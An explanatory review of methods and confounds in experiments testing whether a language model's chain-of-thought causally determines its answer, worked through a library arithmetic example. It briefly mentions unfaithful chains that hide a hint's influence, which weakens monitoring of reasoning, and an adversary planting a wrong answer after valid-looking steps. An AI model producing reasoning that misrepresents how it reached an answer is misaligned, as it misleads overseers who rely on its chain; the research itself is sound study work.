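# Controls for confounds in experiments on whether chain-of-thought reasoning drives a model's answer

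## What the experiments do and what can mislead them

A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far, so anything in the chain can influence the answer. Chains often raise scores. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave multiple-choice algebra problems to a model with 175 billion parameters, and it got 28% right without a chain and 43% with one. On easy school science questions, the same model scored 96% either way.

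Researchers edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, because neither a higher score with chain-of-thought nor the reasoning's position before the answer is enough to show what the reasoning text did. However, the same change in the answer can have several causes.

The example throughout is a small arithmetic problem. A library has 6 shelves with 15 books on each. Readers borrow 30 books and bring back 12. How many books are on the shelves now? A model might write: "Six shelves of 15 hold 90 books. After readers borrow 30, 60 remain. With 12 back, there are 72. The answer is 72." The last sentence is the answer statement, and 72 is correct.

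### Generation and readout

The model handles the library problem in two stages. During generation, it writes the chain, producing 90, 60 and 72 in order, with the earlier numbers available as input for each later one. At readout, it turns the finished chain into a final answer. The chain already contains 72 twice, so the model could answer by copying it. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the model copied the number or calculated it again.

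Several papers distinguish generating the reasoning from using it to answer, but their terms differ. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) calls the two stages "rationale generation" and "answer readout". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) calls the second stage "consumption time", and *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) calls it "probe time".

There is also a theoretical reason to keep the stages apart. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, so the number of calculations that can build on one another in a single pass is fixed, however long the problem is. Writing a token and feeding it back in gives the model another pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that once the chain ends, the model has only one such pass to produce the answer.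 On tasks that a fixed number of passes cannot solve, the step-by-step work must then happen in the chain. Their proofs concern problems that grow in length and give no bound for a three-step sum about library books, which a capable model may well solve in one pass.

Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, after each step of its own chain and asked for the answer immediately. The test used 200 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 2% after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% with the whole chain. Of the problems the model eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after one step. The answer was therefore rarely available early, but the later rise is harder to interpret because a longer piece of the chain is also more likely to state the answer explicitly. When Garcia gave the same model correct steps followed by a wrong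 answer statement, it gave the wrong answer in 63% of trials. The two findings are compatible because a model can need the steps to reach an answer, yet make little use of them when an answer is already written at the end.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

The question can affect the answer by two routes, and both can operate at once. In the first, the question shapes the steps in the chain, and some or all of those steps shape the answer. The second route is direct. The model may solve the library problem in a single pass or recall the answer from training, and then the chain makes no difference to the answer, even if every line of it is correct.

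An experimenter who changes nothing sees the answer 72 in each case. To separate the routes, she holds the question fixed and changes the chain. If the answer changes, something in the chain was affecting it. If the answer stays at 72, either the direct route was enough or the edit left intact the part of the chain that the model used. To measure what the direct route can do alone, she removes the chain altogether. This gives question-only accuracy, the share of problems that the model gets right when it must answer immediately.

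Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, put the picture into the formal language of structural causal models, diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. They used three variables: the instruction Z, the chain X and the answer Y. To test the arrow from chain to answer they estimated

E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z),

where do(X) means that the researchers set the chain themselves instead of taking the one the model wrote. A second test held the chain constant and altered the instruction. The results sorted each pairing of model and task into one of four types. In a "causal chain" the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a "common cause" it produces both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. "Full connection" has all the arrows, and in "isolation" neither the instruction nor the chain affects the answer.

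The researchers reached different conclusions about GPT-3.5-Turbo on two tasks. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 74.2% with its own chains of thought, 100% with perfect chains and 1.8% when the researchers replaced the numbers in the chain with random ones. Changing the instruction had almost no effect. They classed this as a causal chain, in which the reasoning determines the answer. When the model added long numbers, neither perfect nor corrupted chains made a significant difference to accuracy, but hinting at a wrong answer in the instruction cut accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8%. They concluded that on this task the model was explaining an answer it already had.

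The diagrams are useful, but the edits behind them were coarse. Bao and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction and the hints in it but kept the question constant, so their second test does not measure how well the model could solve the question unaided. The fall to 1.8% on GSM8K could have happened because the model recalculated from corrupted steps or because it copied a corrupted result from the end of the chain. An arrow from chain to answer does not show which part of the chain affected the answer.

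### Causing an answer and describing how the model reached it

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. Faithfulness in this sense is different from causing the answer, and either can occur without the other. If the model copies 72 from the last sentence of the library chain, the chain causes the answer, but the sentences about borrowing and returning do not describe how the readout arrived at it. If the network instead works out 90, 60 and 72 internally in one pass and then writes down those steps, the chain describes the calculation well, but deleting it would not change the answer.

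For this reason, a successful edit shows less than it may seem to. He et al. state that their theorems, which tie accuracy to the content of the chain, do not require the chain to be faithful or even readable. Lanham et al. could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and they presented their edits as ways to rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness, none of them conclusive alone. Liu uses "faithful" more narrowly, to describe a readout in which the answer depends on the intermediate calculations in the chain and not on surface features such as which number comes last. Edits can address whether a readout is faithful in this sense because that is a causal question.

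### The four edits of 2023

Lanham and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They sampled 100 chains for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks, with an average length of four sentences, and changed them in four ways. Applied to the library problem, the edits would look like this:

| Edit | What the chain becomes | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | "Six shelves of 15 hold 90 books." | The answer was already fixed before the reasoning (post-hoc reasoning) |
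| Adding a mistake | "Six shelves of 15 hold 80 books", after which the model writes the rest | Post-hoc reasoning again |
| Paraphrasing | "There are 90 books, 15 on each of 6 shelves", after which the model writes the rest | The exact phrasing carries hidden information |
| Replacing it with filler | A row of dots | The longer text merely gives the network more computation |

For the first edit, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn, from no text up to the full chain, and counted how often the answer matched the one given after the complete chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. How much the chain changed the answer did not track how much it improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second of the eight tasks for how much the chain altered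 the answer, but the chain raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

In the test that added mistakes, another model wrote a wrong version of one sentence in the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the question asked for 24% of 30%, and the edit changed the 24 to 20. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake changed the answer, but the list of options also affected which answer the model chose.

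Accuracy stayed about the same when the reasoning was paraphrased and did not improve with filler, so on these tasks the benefit of the reasoning did not seem to come from information hidden in its wording or from extra computation.

Cutting and filler affect only the readout, but after a mistake or a paraphrase, the model generates the rest of the chain itself. It may carry an error forward into a new answer statement and then copy that statement. In that case, a changed answer would show that the chain mattered, but not that the readout used the steps. For a similar reason, Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase whole chains, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and would trivially lead the model to repeat it.

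### Supplied chains and the copying claim

The later experiments mostly isolate the readout with a supplied chain, which is text that the experimenter places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Papers also call this prefix injection, prefilling or teacher forcing. In Liu's version, the question goes in the user's turn. The chain, edited or not, goes at the start of the model's turn, followed by four hash signs, the delimiter that comes before the final answer in GSM8K. The model then has only the answer left to write.

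For the library problem, the experimenter could supply the correct steps and then add the sentence "Therefore, the answer is 45." The planted 45 is a distractor. Liu gives a similar case from GSM8K, with the same planted sentence and a correct answer of 72. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answered 45. This shows that the final sentence influenced the answer and that the correct steps did not prevent it. An answer of 72 would have been more ambiguous, because the model might have worked from the steps, copied the 72 that appeared earlier, or solved the problem without the chain.

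Interest in copying grew partly out of a puzzling result. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models can extract answers from a chain almost as well when its lines are in random order. If the models followed the argument step by step to extract the answer, shuffling the lines should hurt their accuracy.

Two preprints from May 2026 claim that models can copy a stated answer rather than derive it from the reasoning steps. Liu concludes that in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, tested on GSM8K, the final answer depends mainly on the last number in an answer-like context and little on the steps before it. Garcia reports that open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) tend to follow an explicit answer statement over correct steps. This tendency is strong at 3 to 7 billion parameters, weaker at 14 billion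 and almost absent at 32 billion.

Even within that range, the claim has exceptions. Gemma-2-2B, one of Liu's three models, rejected most planted numbers. Wang and Wei, who worked mainly with multiple-choice questions, found that removing the answer statements had almost no effect.

The claim matters to people who monitor chains for signs of bad reasoning or bad intent, and to those who train models with process rewards, which score each step. Both practices assume that the steps affect the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge reasoning by the faithfulness and validity of its written steps, not just by final-answer accuracy. If the readout ignores the steps, high scores for them are weak evidence of where the answer came from. Liu adds that an adversary could supply valid-looking steps and insert a wrong answer at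 the end. He limits this concern to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and makes no claim about generation. Even if the readout copies the number, a monitor that reads the steps of a model's own chain may still be seeing the work that produced that number.

### Rival explanations

Apart from the direct route from the question, several things could produce results that look like copying or conceal it:

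- The model may retrieve by meaning, and output 72 because it fits the question, wherever it stands.
- Recency may be responsible, if later text of any kind weighs more than earlier text.
- The wording "the answer is" may invite repetition where a bare 45 would not.
- The program that parses the output may pick out the wrong number and so misstate the answer.
- The model may have memorised the problem and its answer during training.
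- The edit may produce so odd a text that the model fails for that reason alone.

He et al. describe a general form of the last difficulty. When accuracy drops after someone erases, truncates or shuffles a chain, the cause may be the chain itself or how the model processes it.

A control is a comparison in which the hypothesis and a rival predict different results. With the library chain intact, copying from the end and retrieval by meaning both predict 72. With 45 planted at the end, copying predicts 45 and retrieval still predicts 72. An answer of 45 is evidence against retrieval, but the model could have chosen that number because of its position or because of the phrase around it. To test these explanations, the experimenter has to move the number or remove the phrase. Liu lists ten alternatives and assigns evidence to each. The experimenter needs to check the direct route before any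 of them, because if the model answers 72 with no chain at all, the same answer after an edit is no evidence that the chain did anything.

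## Measure how well the model does without the chain

Garcia ran into the direct route in preliminary tests on easy arithmetic comparisons, where models got a large fraction of the items right from the question alone. He therefore makes question-only accuracy the first check in any corruption study. His requirement is

acc(f, D) − acc∅(D) > ε,

where acc(f, D) is the accuracy of model f on problem set D with the intact chain, acc∅(D) is its question-only accuracy, and ε is a minimum gap above zero. A paired test must show that the gap is significant (p < 0.05). Only then does a fall in accuracy after an edit count as evidence about the edited part of the chain. The test counts the problems that the model gets right only with the chain and those that it gets right only without it. If the chain made no difference, the two counts should be about equal.

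| Problems | Model | Intact chain | Question only | Gap in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (100) | Qwen 2.5-3B | 97.0% | 6.0% | 91.0 (85.0 to 96.0) | < 0.001 |
| Hard-v3 (60) | Phi-3-mini | 80.0% | 23.3% | 56.7 (41.7 to 71.7) | < 0.001 |
| Hard-v3 (60) | Qwen 2.5-3B | 18.3% | 8.3% | 10.0 (−1.7 to 21.7) | 0.18 |

Hard-v3 is a synthetic set that Garcia built to suppress question-only shortcuts. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 11 of its 60 problems with the chain and 5 without it. The p-value for this difference, 0.18, is consistent with ten problems solved only with the chain and four solved only without it. Sixty problems are too few to settle a gap of this size, so the result does not show that the chain was useless. Garcia calls the case borderline and treats this model's other Hard-v3 results as descriptive, although corrupting the early steps did lower its accuracy significantly.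 Garcia had also kept only problems with question-only accuracy below 50% in three earlier runs, so the low question-only scores are partly a result of selection.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a model that passes may still solve some problems without a chain. Phi-3-mini solved nearly a quarter of the Hard-v3 problems that way, and its answers to those could stay the same however the chain was edited. Answering without a chain also seems to matter more in some larger models. Across Garcia's GSM8K tests, question-only accuracy was 27% for Qwen 2.5-14B and 30% for Qwen 2.5-32B, but at most 16% for the other eight models. This affects how to interpret his finding that the 32-billion-parameter model almost never followed a planted wrong answer. It got 94% of those problems right, and its ability to answer without a chain could account for about a third of those correct answers,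 so most of them must have depended on something in the chain.

Very low scores need checking too. Garcia reports 0% for Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, which could mean that the models cannot solve the problems in one pass or that they did not give a readable answer in that format. Liu reduces the second risk by putting only the answer delimiter in the model's turn, so that the answer comes next. On problems that his three models could solve with a chain, Qwen2.5-1.5B then scored 10.6%, Llama-3.2-1B 1.9% and Gemma-2-2B 1.4%. These scores are the baseline for his other conditions. When he cut the chain before the correct answer first appeared, Qwen scored 39.9%, compared with 10.6% without the chain, so the remaining text clearly helped.

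### When an intact chain does not produce the right answer

The ceiling of an experiment is the model's score when it is given an intact chain, and it can be far below 100%. Liu gave Gemma-2-2B intact chains for 331 problems it had already solved, and it answered only 60.4% of them correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100% and Llama-3.2-1B 99.6% on their own sets of solved problems. Liu attributes Gemma's shortfall to how the supplied-chain format interacts with its chat template, the fixed markup around each turn of a conversation. Editing the chains could therefore lower Gemma's score by at most 60.4 points.

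To compare the models, Liu divides each effect by the model's ceiling. One such effect, the copy contribution, is the accuracy gained by leaving the correct answer in a chain whose other numbers are corrupted. Gemma scored 0.580 with the correct answer left in and 0.037 without it, a difference of 0.543. Dividing this by Gemma's ceiling of 0.604 gives 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.92 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, so the effects are similar after the division, although the raw effects range from 54 to 92 percentage points.

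The correction assumes that the format problem removes the same share of correct answers in every condition, and that the problems lost this way resemble the rest. If Gemma would have used the steps on the lost problems, 0.90 overstates how much it copies, and the ratio can't show whether this is the case.

Sometimes the correction visibly fails. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of newly generated variants of GSM8K problems, Gemma appeared to retain 117% of the chain's benefit after Liu shuffled the steps. Gemma had scored higher with the shuffled steps than with the intact chain, so the intact score was not a ceiling. Liu calls the figure uninterpretable. In his distractor tests, he leaves Gemma out of the main comparison because its score with an intact chain was below his 80% threshold. The same rule would have excluded the 0.90. In describing the set-up, Liu also writes that Gemma succeeded with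 about 99% of intact chains in the corruption test, which is hard to reconcile with 60.4%.

Garcia reports a similar case, in which Phi-3-mini scored 34% on GSM8K with intact chains that ended in the correct answer, but 90% when he replaced the answer statement with a neutral sentence. A problem with the output format or its parsing seems a more likely cause of the 34% than his suggestion that explicit answers sometimes override the model's reasoning, because the explicit answers in this condition were correct. Dividing by 0.34 would not correct such a measurement. It would be better to find a format in which the model scores well with the intact chain before editing anything.

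When both floor and ceiling are sound, the experimenter can use them together. Liu calculates retention, the share of the chain's benefit that survives a change, as

retention = (changed chain − no chain) / (intact chain − no chain).

Suppose a model scores 10% with no chain, 60% with an intact chain and 40% with a shuffled chain. Shuffling then preserves (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 60%, of the improvement from the chain. Dividing 40 by 60 would give 67%, which is too high because it includes answers the model could give without the chain. On multiple-choice tasks, the score to subtract is the accuracy expected from random guessing instead.

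### Keeping only the problems a model can solve

In the main tests, Liu gave each model problems it had already solved (335 of 500 for Qwen, 228 for Llama and 331 for Gemma), because an edit can't turn an answer wrong if it is already wrong. But each model then gets a different set of problems, weighted towards those it finds easy, so differences between the models' results partly reflect differences between the sets.

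Selection also pushes scores towards 100%, which leaves little room for correct steps to improve them. Qwen scored 100% when the chain contained the correct answer but its other numbers were corrupted, so restoring those numbers could not raise the score. Liu therefore repeated the test with a weaker configuration, the Qwen base model without worked examples, which scored 73.5% on 200 problems with the other numbers corrupted. Restoring them added 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 6.0. At least in that model, the steps contributed little even though the score had room to rise.

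To check the pattern without selecting problems, Liu let the models write their own chains on all 500. When they got a problem wrong, their answer matched the last number in the chain 90.5% to 95.7% of the time. This makes it less likely that the pattern exists only on solved problems. But it is weaker evidence of copying than Liu suggests, because a model that made a mistake in its last step and then followed its reasoning faithfully would produce the same match.

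One of Garcia's results depends on a more severe selection. Qwen 2.5-7B solved 197 of 300 problems when the chain stated the answer, but only 76 of those when a neutral sentence replaced that statement. On those 76, removing the answer statement made the model about nine times less sensitive to corruption at the end of the chain. This result covers only a quarter of the original set and leaves out the 121 problems on which the model most needed the statement, so Garcia ranks it as secondary evidence. The same rule kept 299 of 300 problems for Qwen3-8B, so selection could hardly have affected that model's result.

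### How accuracy can pass for unfaithfulness

Comparing answers with and without a chain can also mislead. To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer in both conditions and took a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and fell in larger models.

But a model that is right both with and without the chain gives the same answer both times. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% on easy science questions in both conditions, so its two answers had to agree on at least about 92% of them, however it used the chain. The measure is therefore bound to make a model look unfaithful on a task it does well without the chain.

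Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on the same eight benchmarks with three families of open models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The raw measure again gave a V-shaped pattern in one family, Pythia DPO, but the turning point was at 1 billion parameters. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness rose with size, starting from the smallest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

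They also found a problem at the small end. A model that cannot do the task and always picks option A gives the same answer twice, and so looks unfaithful. To correct for this, they asked each question twice without a chain, with the options in a different random order the second time, and recorded how often the model picked the same letter. They then calculated

normalised unfaithfulness = (same answer with and without chain) / (same letter after reordering).

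The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, divided by the share on which it picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that follows the content of four options picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so if it gives the same answer with and without a chain on 90% of questions, it scores about 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. The score is therefore relative and can exceed 1.

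After normalisation, the high scores of the weak Pythia models fell and the V shape became much shallower. The correlation with accuracy became far stronger, with R² (the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for) rising from 0.025 to 0.740. Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason not to measure faithfulness by how often the chain changes the answer. Some of the correlation probably comes from the formula, because the denominator shrinks as a model gets better at following the content of the options. The raw measure has a problem regardless of that correlation. If a model gives the same answer with and without the chain, it didn't need the chain to reach that answer, but it may still have used the chain when it had one. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold in their parameters the information that a chain would spell out.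 Agreement between the two answers is useful for Garcia's purpose, as a warning that edits will be hard to interpret, but it is poor evidence that a chain is unfaithful.

### Extra tokens as extra computation

A chain can also raise accuracy well above the floor because its tokens give the model extra forward passes, whatever the text contains. Lanham and colleagues found no such gain when they used rows of dots as filler, even though they tried lengths for each question from zero up to the longest of 100 sampled chains, in steps of five tokens.

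On two of the eight tasks, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the rows of dots grew longer. The researchers suggest this happened because such text was unlike anything in training. This unfamiliarity also limits what the result shows, because a model might be able to use extra passes over ordinary text but not over dots. Garcia cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens served as implicit computation steps, so the 2023 result does not hold for every model.

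Liu's 2026 experiments allow a comparison with more natural text. In one condition, he changed every number in the chain, including the answer, but kept the words. Qwen scored 7.3% with this altered chain and 10.6% with no chain on nearly the same problems. Llama scored 7.9% and 1.9%, and Gemma 0% and 1.4%. Only Llama did better with the longer text, by six points, so length alone explains little of the chain's benefit in these models. This comparison could miss a small gain from the additional passes, though, because wrong numbers can also mislead a model.

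Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, test whether a chain is faithful by replacing all of it with filler, a single set of three dots. They count the chain as faithful if the answer changes. Because this removes the content and nearly all the extra tokens together, it can show that the chain mattered but not whether the model needed its content or its length. They applied this filler test to chains that another test had labelled unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had changed the answer. In many settings more than 20% of these chains passed the filler test, and 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint.

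### Measuring the direct route when a chain is present

Question-only accuracy cannot show how much the direct route contributes once a chain is present. Two groups have tried to estimate that.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, intervened inside the network. They ran a prompt without a chain and recorded its activations, the internal values that the network computes at each token. They then pasted these values over the chain's positions in a matching prompt that did contain a chain, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell. As a control, they pasted values into the same number of random positions outside the chain. With Δcot for the first fall and Δctrl for the second, both set to zero if the probability rose, their measure of the chain's influence is

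CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) / (Δcot + Δctrl).

If patching the chain causes a fall of 3 and patching elsewhere causes a fall of 1, the CMI is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The researchers call 1 − CMI the bypass score and treat a high value as a sign that the answer does not depend on the chain.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tried this on eight prompts with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Both factual questions gave a CMI of 0, the three arithmetic items ranged from 0 to 0.125, and the three logic items gave 0, 0.367 and 0.564. They conclude that models often bypass the chain, but these eight items cannot support so broad a claim. Their text also gives the highest CMI as 0.375, while their table lists 0.564. More seriously, the log-probability of the reference answer was between −12 and −25 before they changed anything. Even the most likely reference answer had a probability of only about five in a million,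 so the probe tracked answers the model would almost never have given.

The prompts may explain this. In the published list, the prompts with and without a chain both end with the reference answer already filled in, for example "Final answer: 120", so the model doesn't need the steps to find it. A CMI of 0 is also ambiguous, because the formula gives 0 whenever the control patch does as much damage as the chain patch, even if both do a lot of damage.

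Zaman and Srivastava offer better evidence, from a method that changes only text. They put a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and looked at cases where the model switched to B but did not mention the hint in its chain. This gave them two versions of the question, x without the hint and x_h with it, and two chains, c and c_h, which the model had written for x and x_h. By recombining them, they could estimate two effects on p, the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions:

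direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

To measure the direct effect, researchers show the model the hint but give it the chain it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint and give the model the chain it wrote with the hint. If the chain had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

With the professor hint, it was above zero for all three models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on all three question sets. In Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect on two of the sets, while in Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata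 hint was negative, meaning the chain made the hinted answer less likely.

These effects concern a hint, so they do not measure how well a model can solve the question directly. They may also be smaller on other questions, because the sample includes only cases in which the hint succeeded. The language model used to check whether chains mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. It detected only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of those it flagged were real, so some chains classified as not mentioning the hint did mention it. This matters more for the claim that chains can be faithful without mentioning the hint than for the finding that chains influence answers.

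The copying question is hard to settle with c_h because a chain written under the hint may well end by stating the hinted answer, B. The whole indirect effect could then come from the model copying B from the last sentence, with no contribution from the earlier steps.

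## Separate the written answer from the steps before it

The library chain ends with "With 12 back, there are 72. The answer is 72." These sentences contain both the last reasoning step and the answer, so corrupting them damages both. If 72 is changed to 73 and the model answers 73, it may have followed the faulty last step, or it may have copied the stated answer without using the steps. The early sentences don't mention 72, so corrupting them damages only the reasoning. An experiment that corrupts one part of the chain at a time will therefore tend to find that the end matters most, even if the model uses only the final number.

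Garcia found this pattern in Qwen 2.5-3B. He divided the reference solutions of GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping plus with minus and times with divide, and by adding one to numbers. Accuracy fell from 97% to 21% when he corrupted the last third, but was 98% when he corrupted the first third and 97% when he corrupted the middle third. These figures alone suggest that the model depends on the last steps of the calculation.

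### Corrupting every number except the answer

One way to separate the two is to damage the steps and spare the answer. Liu compared intact chains with two corrupted versions. In one he changed every number, by about 30% up or down and by at least 1. In the other he changed the same numbers but left the correct answer wherever it occurred. For the library problem, the two versions could look like this:

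- Every number wrong: "Six shelves of 19 hold 63 books. After readers borrow 39, 78 remain. With 9 back, there are 51. The answer is 51."
- Only the answer right: "Six shelves of 19 hold 63 books. After readers borrow 39, 78 remain. With 9 back, there are 72. The answer is 72."

The copy contribution is the accuracy on the second version minus the accuracy on the first. Restoring the other numbers as well gives the intact chain, and any further gain in accuracy comes from the correct steps.

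| Model | Every number wrong | Only the answer right | Intact chain | Copy contribution (points) | Added by correct steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 87.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.7% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 54.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen base model | 0.5% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 73.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma base model | 0.5% | 34.0% | 43.5% | 33.5 | 9.5 |

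Liu concludes that correct steps add essentially no information to the readout, because they added 2.0 points in the Qwen base model, where they had room to help. The Gemma base model fits that conclusion less well. It also had plenty of room, and correct steps added 9.5 points, more than a fifth of the intact chain's total contribution. Liu gives no uncertainty interval for this figure, which comes from 200 problems. In his brief tests of larger models, correct steps added 5.0 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B.

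Another reason for caution about the Gemma figures is that Liu had to drop 51 Gemma problems in which the correct answer survived the corruption by accident, compared with 5 each for Qwen and Llama. He reports that putting these problems back leaves the copy contribution at 78.9 points or more in every model, but that can't be true of Gemma, which scored only 58.0% with the answer present.

The comparison also doesn't fully justify the term "copy contribution". The correct answer may occur in several places, so the model could be picking it out because it fits the question rather than because it comes last. The chain with every number wrong ends by stating a wrong answer, so it is not a neutral baseline. The 92 points for Qwen therefore combine the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one. Separating these effects requires a chain that states no answer.

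### Removing the answer statement

Garcia removed the answer statement and left the steps unchanged. If the last sentence of a chain consisted of "The answer is" and a number, a program replaced it with a sentence without a number. He then corrupted each third of the chain as before. The table gives his main results and those for Hard-v3, his synthetic problem set, whose chains never state the answer at the end.

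| Model and problems | Answer statement | Intact steps | First third wrong | Middle third wrong | Last third wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K | Present | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K | Replaced | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | Present | 69.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | Replaced | 54.0% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 51.0% |
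| Phi-3-mini, Hard-v3 | Never had one | 80.0% | 3.3% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

For Qwen 2.5-3B, the loss from corrupting the last third fell from 76 points with the original chains to 4 with the altered ones, where eighteen problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right (p = 0.022). Garcia calls this a nineteenfold reduction and says it compares 300 matched problems, but the two losses probably come from samples of different sizes. In his results tables, he lists 100 problems for the original chains and 300 for the altered ones, while in an appendix he describes both as using the same 100. The 95% interval for the 76-point loss is 67 to 84 points, which is about as wide as 100 problems would produce. With 300, it would be closer to 71 to 81.

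A change of sample can't explain so large a difference, since the interval for the smaller loss runs only from 0.8 to 7.2 points. But the factor of nineteen is very uncertain. Opposite ends of the two intervals give factors as low as 9 and higher than 100.

It is also unclear how much of the last third was left to corrupt. In a chain of four or five sentences, the last third may be only one or two, and one of those now has no numbers. The small loss therefore does not show that the final calculation is unimportant. Qwen 2.5-3B scored about 90% or more whichever third was wrong, compared with 6% without a chain. It needed the chain, but apparently any two thirds of it were usually enough.

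The test on Qwen 2.5-7B uses 300 matched problems. With the answer statement present, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 64.3 percentage points. With the statement replaced, the same corruption raised accuracy by 11.7 points, as 45 problems improved and 10 got worse. This odd result came after replacing the statement had already lowered accuracy from 65.7% (197 of 300) to 27.3%. Garcia gives the original score as 60.6%, but that figure comes from a separate run of 1,000 problems, and accuracy could not have fallen 64.3 points from there.

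The model solved 76 problems in both forms. Corrupting the last third of the chain made it fail 74 of them when the chain stated the answer and 8 when it did not. Garcia attributes the drop itself to problems on which the model needed the answer statement. Part of the drop may come from scoring, though, because this model sometimes put a minus sign before the right number. On a related problem set with the answer line deleted, it scored 32% if the sign counted as an error and 99% if it did not.

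The effect also appeared in Phi-3-mini, where a 21-point loss became a 2-point gain, and in Qwen 2.5-14B, where the loss shrank from 17 points to 2. Qwen3-8B is an exception. With the answer statement present, it lost nothing when Garcia corrupted any third. After he replaced the statement, it lost 8 of 299 problems when he corrupted the last third. Garcia counts this as support for his hypothesis, but the hypothesis predicts that replacing the statement should shrink the loss, and here the loss rose slightly from zero. The model was running in its thinking mode, in which it can reason further before answering, so it may have repaired the corrupted text.

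### What removal shows on other kinds of problem

MATH is a benchmark of competition problems whose solutions end with a boxed answer. Corrupting the last third caused a loss of 63 points when the boxed answer was present, but only 3 points after it was replaced. Corrupting the middle third then caused the largest loss, 15 points. So the steps did affect this model's readout once there was no boxed answer.

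Garcia also tried 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, such as "grateful". Qwen 2.5-3B scored 82% with the full chain, 35% when he deleted the concluding sentence and 9% with no chain. Deleting the conclusion therefore lowered accuracy by 47 points, whereas replacing the answer statement on GSM8K had barely lowered the same model's accuracy. The reason may be that a commonsense chain gives the answer only in its conclusion. An arithmetic chain usually gives it elsewhere too. Deleting "The answer is 72" from the library chain still leaves "there are 72", which the model can copy.

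Hard-v3 reverses the GSM8K pattern. Its early steps name quantities from the question, its later steps calculate with those names, and its last steps don't repeat the result. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third made no significant difference. On GSM8K, corrupting the last third lowered the same model's accuracy by 21 points, and corrupting the first third barely changed it.

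Garcia reads this as evidence that sensitivity follows the place where the chain states the answer. That does not fit Hard-v3, where the first third holds the inputs to the calculation and not its result. A model that relied only on a stated answer could hardly have scored 80% on these chains, which contain none. The collapse is better evidence that this model's readout used the steps when the chain did not state an answer. The comparison is also less controlled than the one within GSM8K, because the problems differ and GPT-4o wrote the corrupted steps for Hard-v3, whereas fixed rules produced those for GSM8K.

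Garcia tested this more directly by adding an answer statement to the Hard-v3 chains. He doesn't name the model, but its question-only accuracy of 8.3% matches that of Qwen 2.5-3B. The model scored 16.7% on the original chains and 56.7% when he added "Therefore, the answer is" with the correct number. When he added a wrong number instead, it scored 0% and repeated the wrong number in 61.7% of trials. Nothing else in the chains changed, so the added sentence must have caused these differences.

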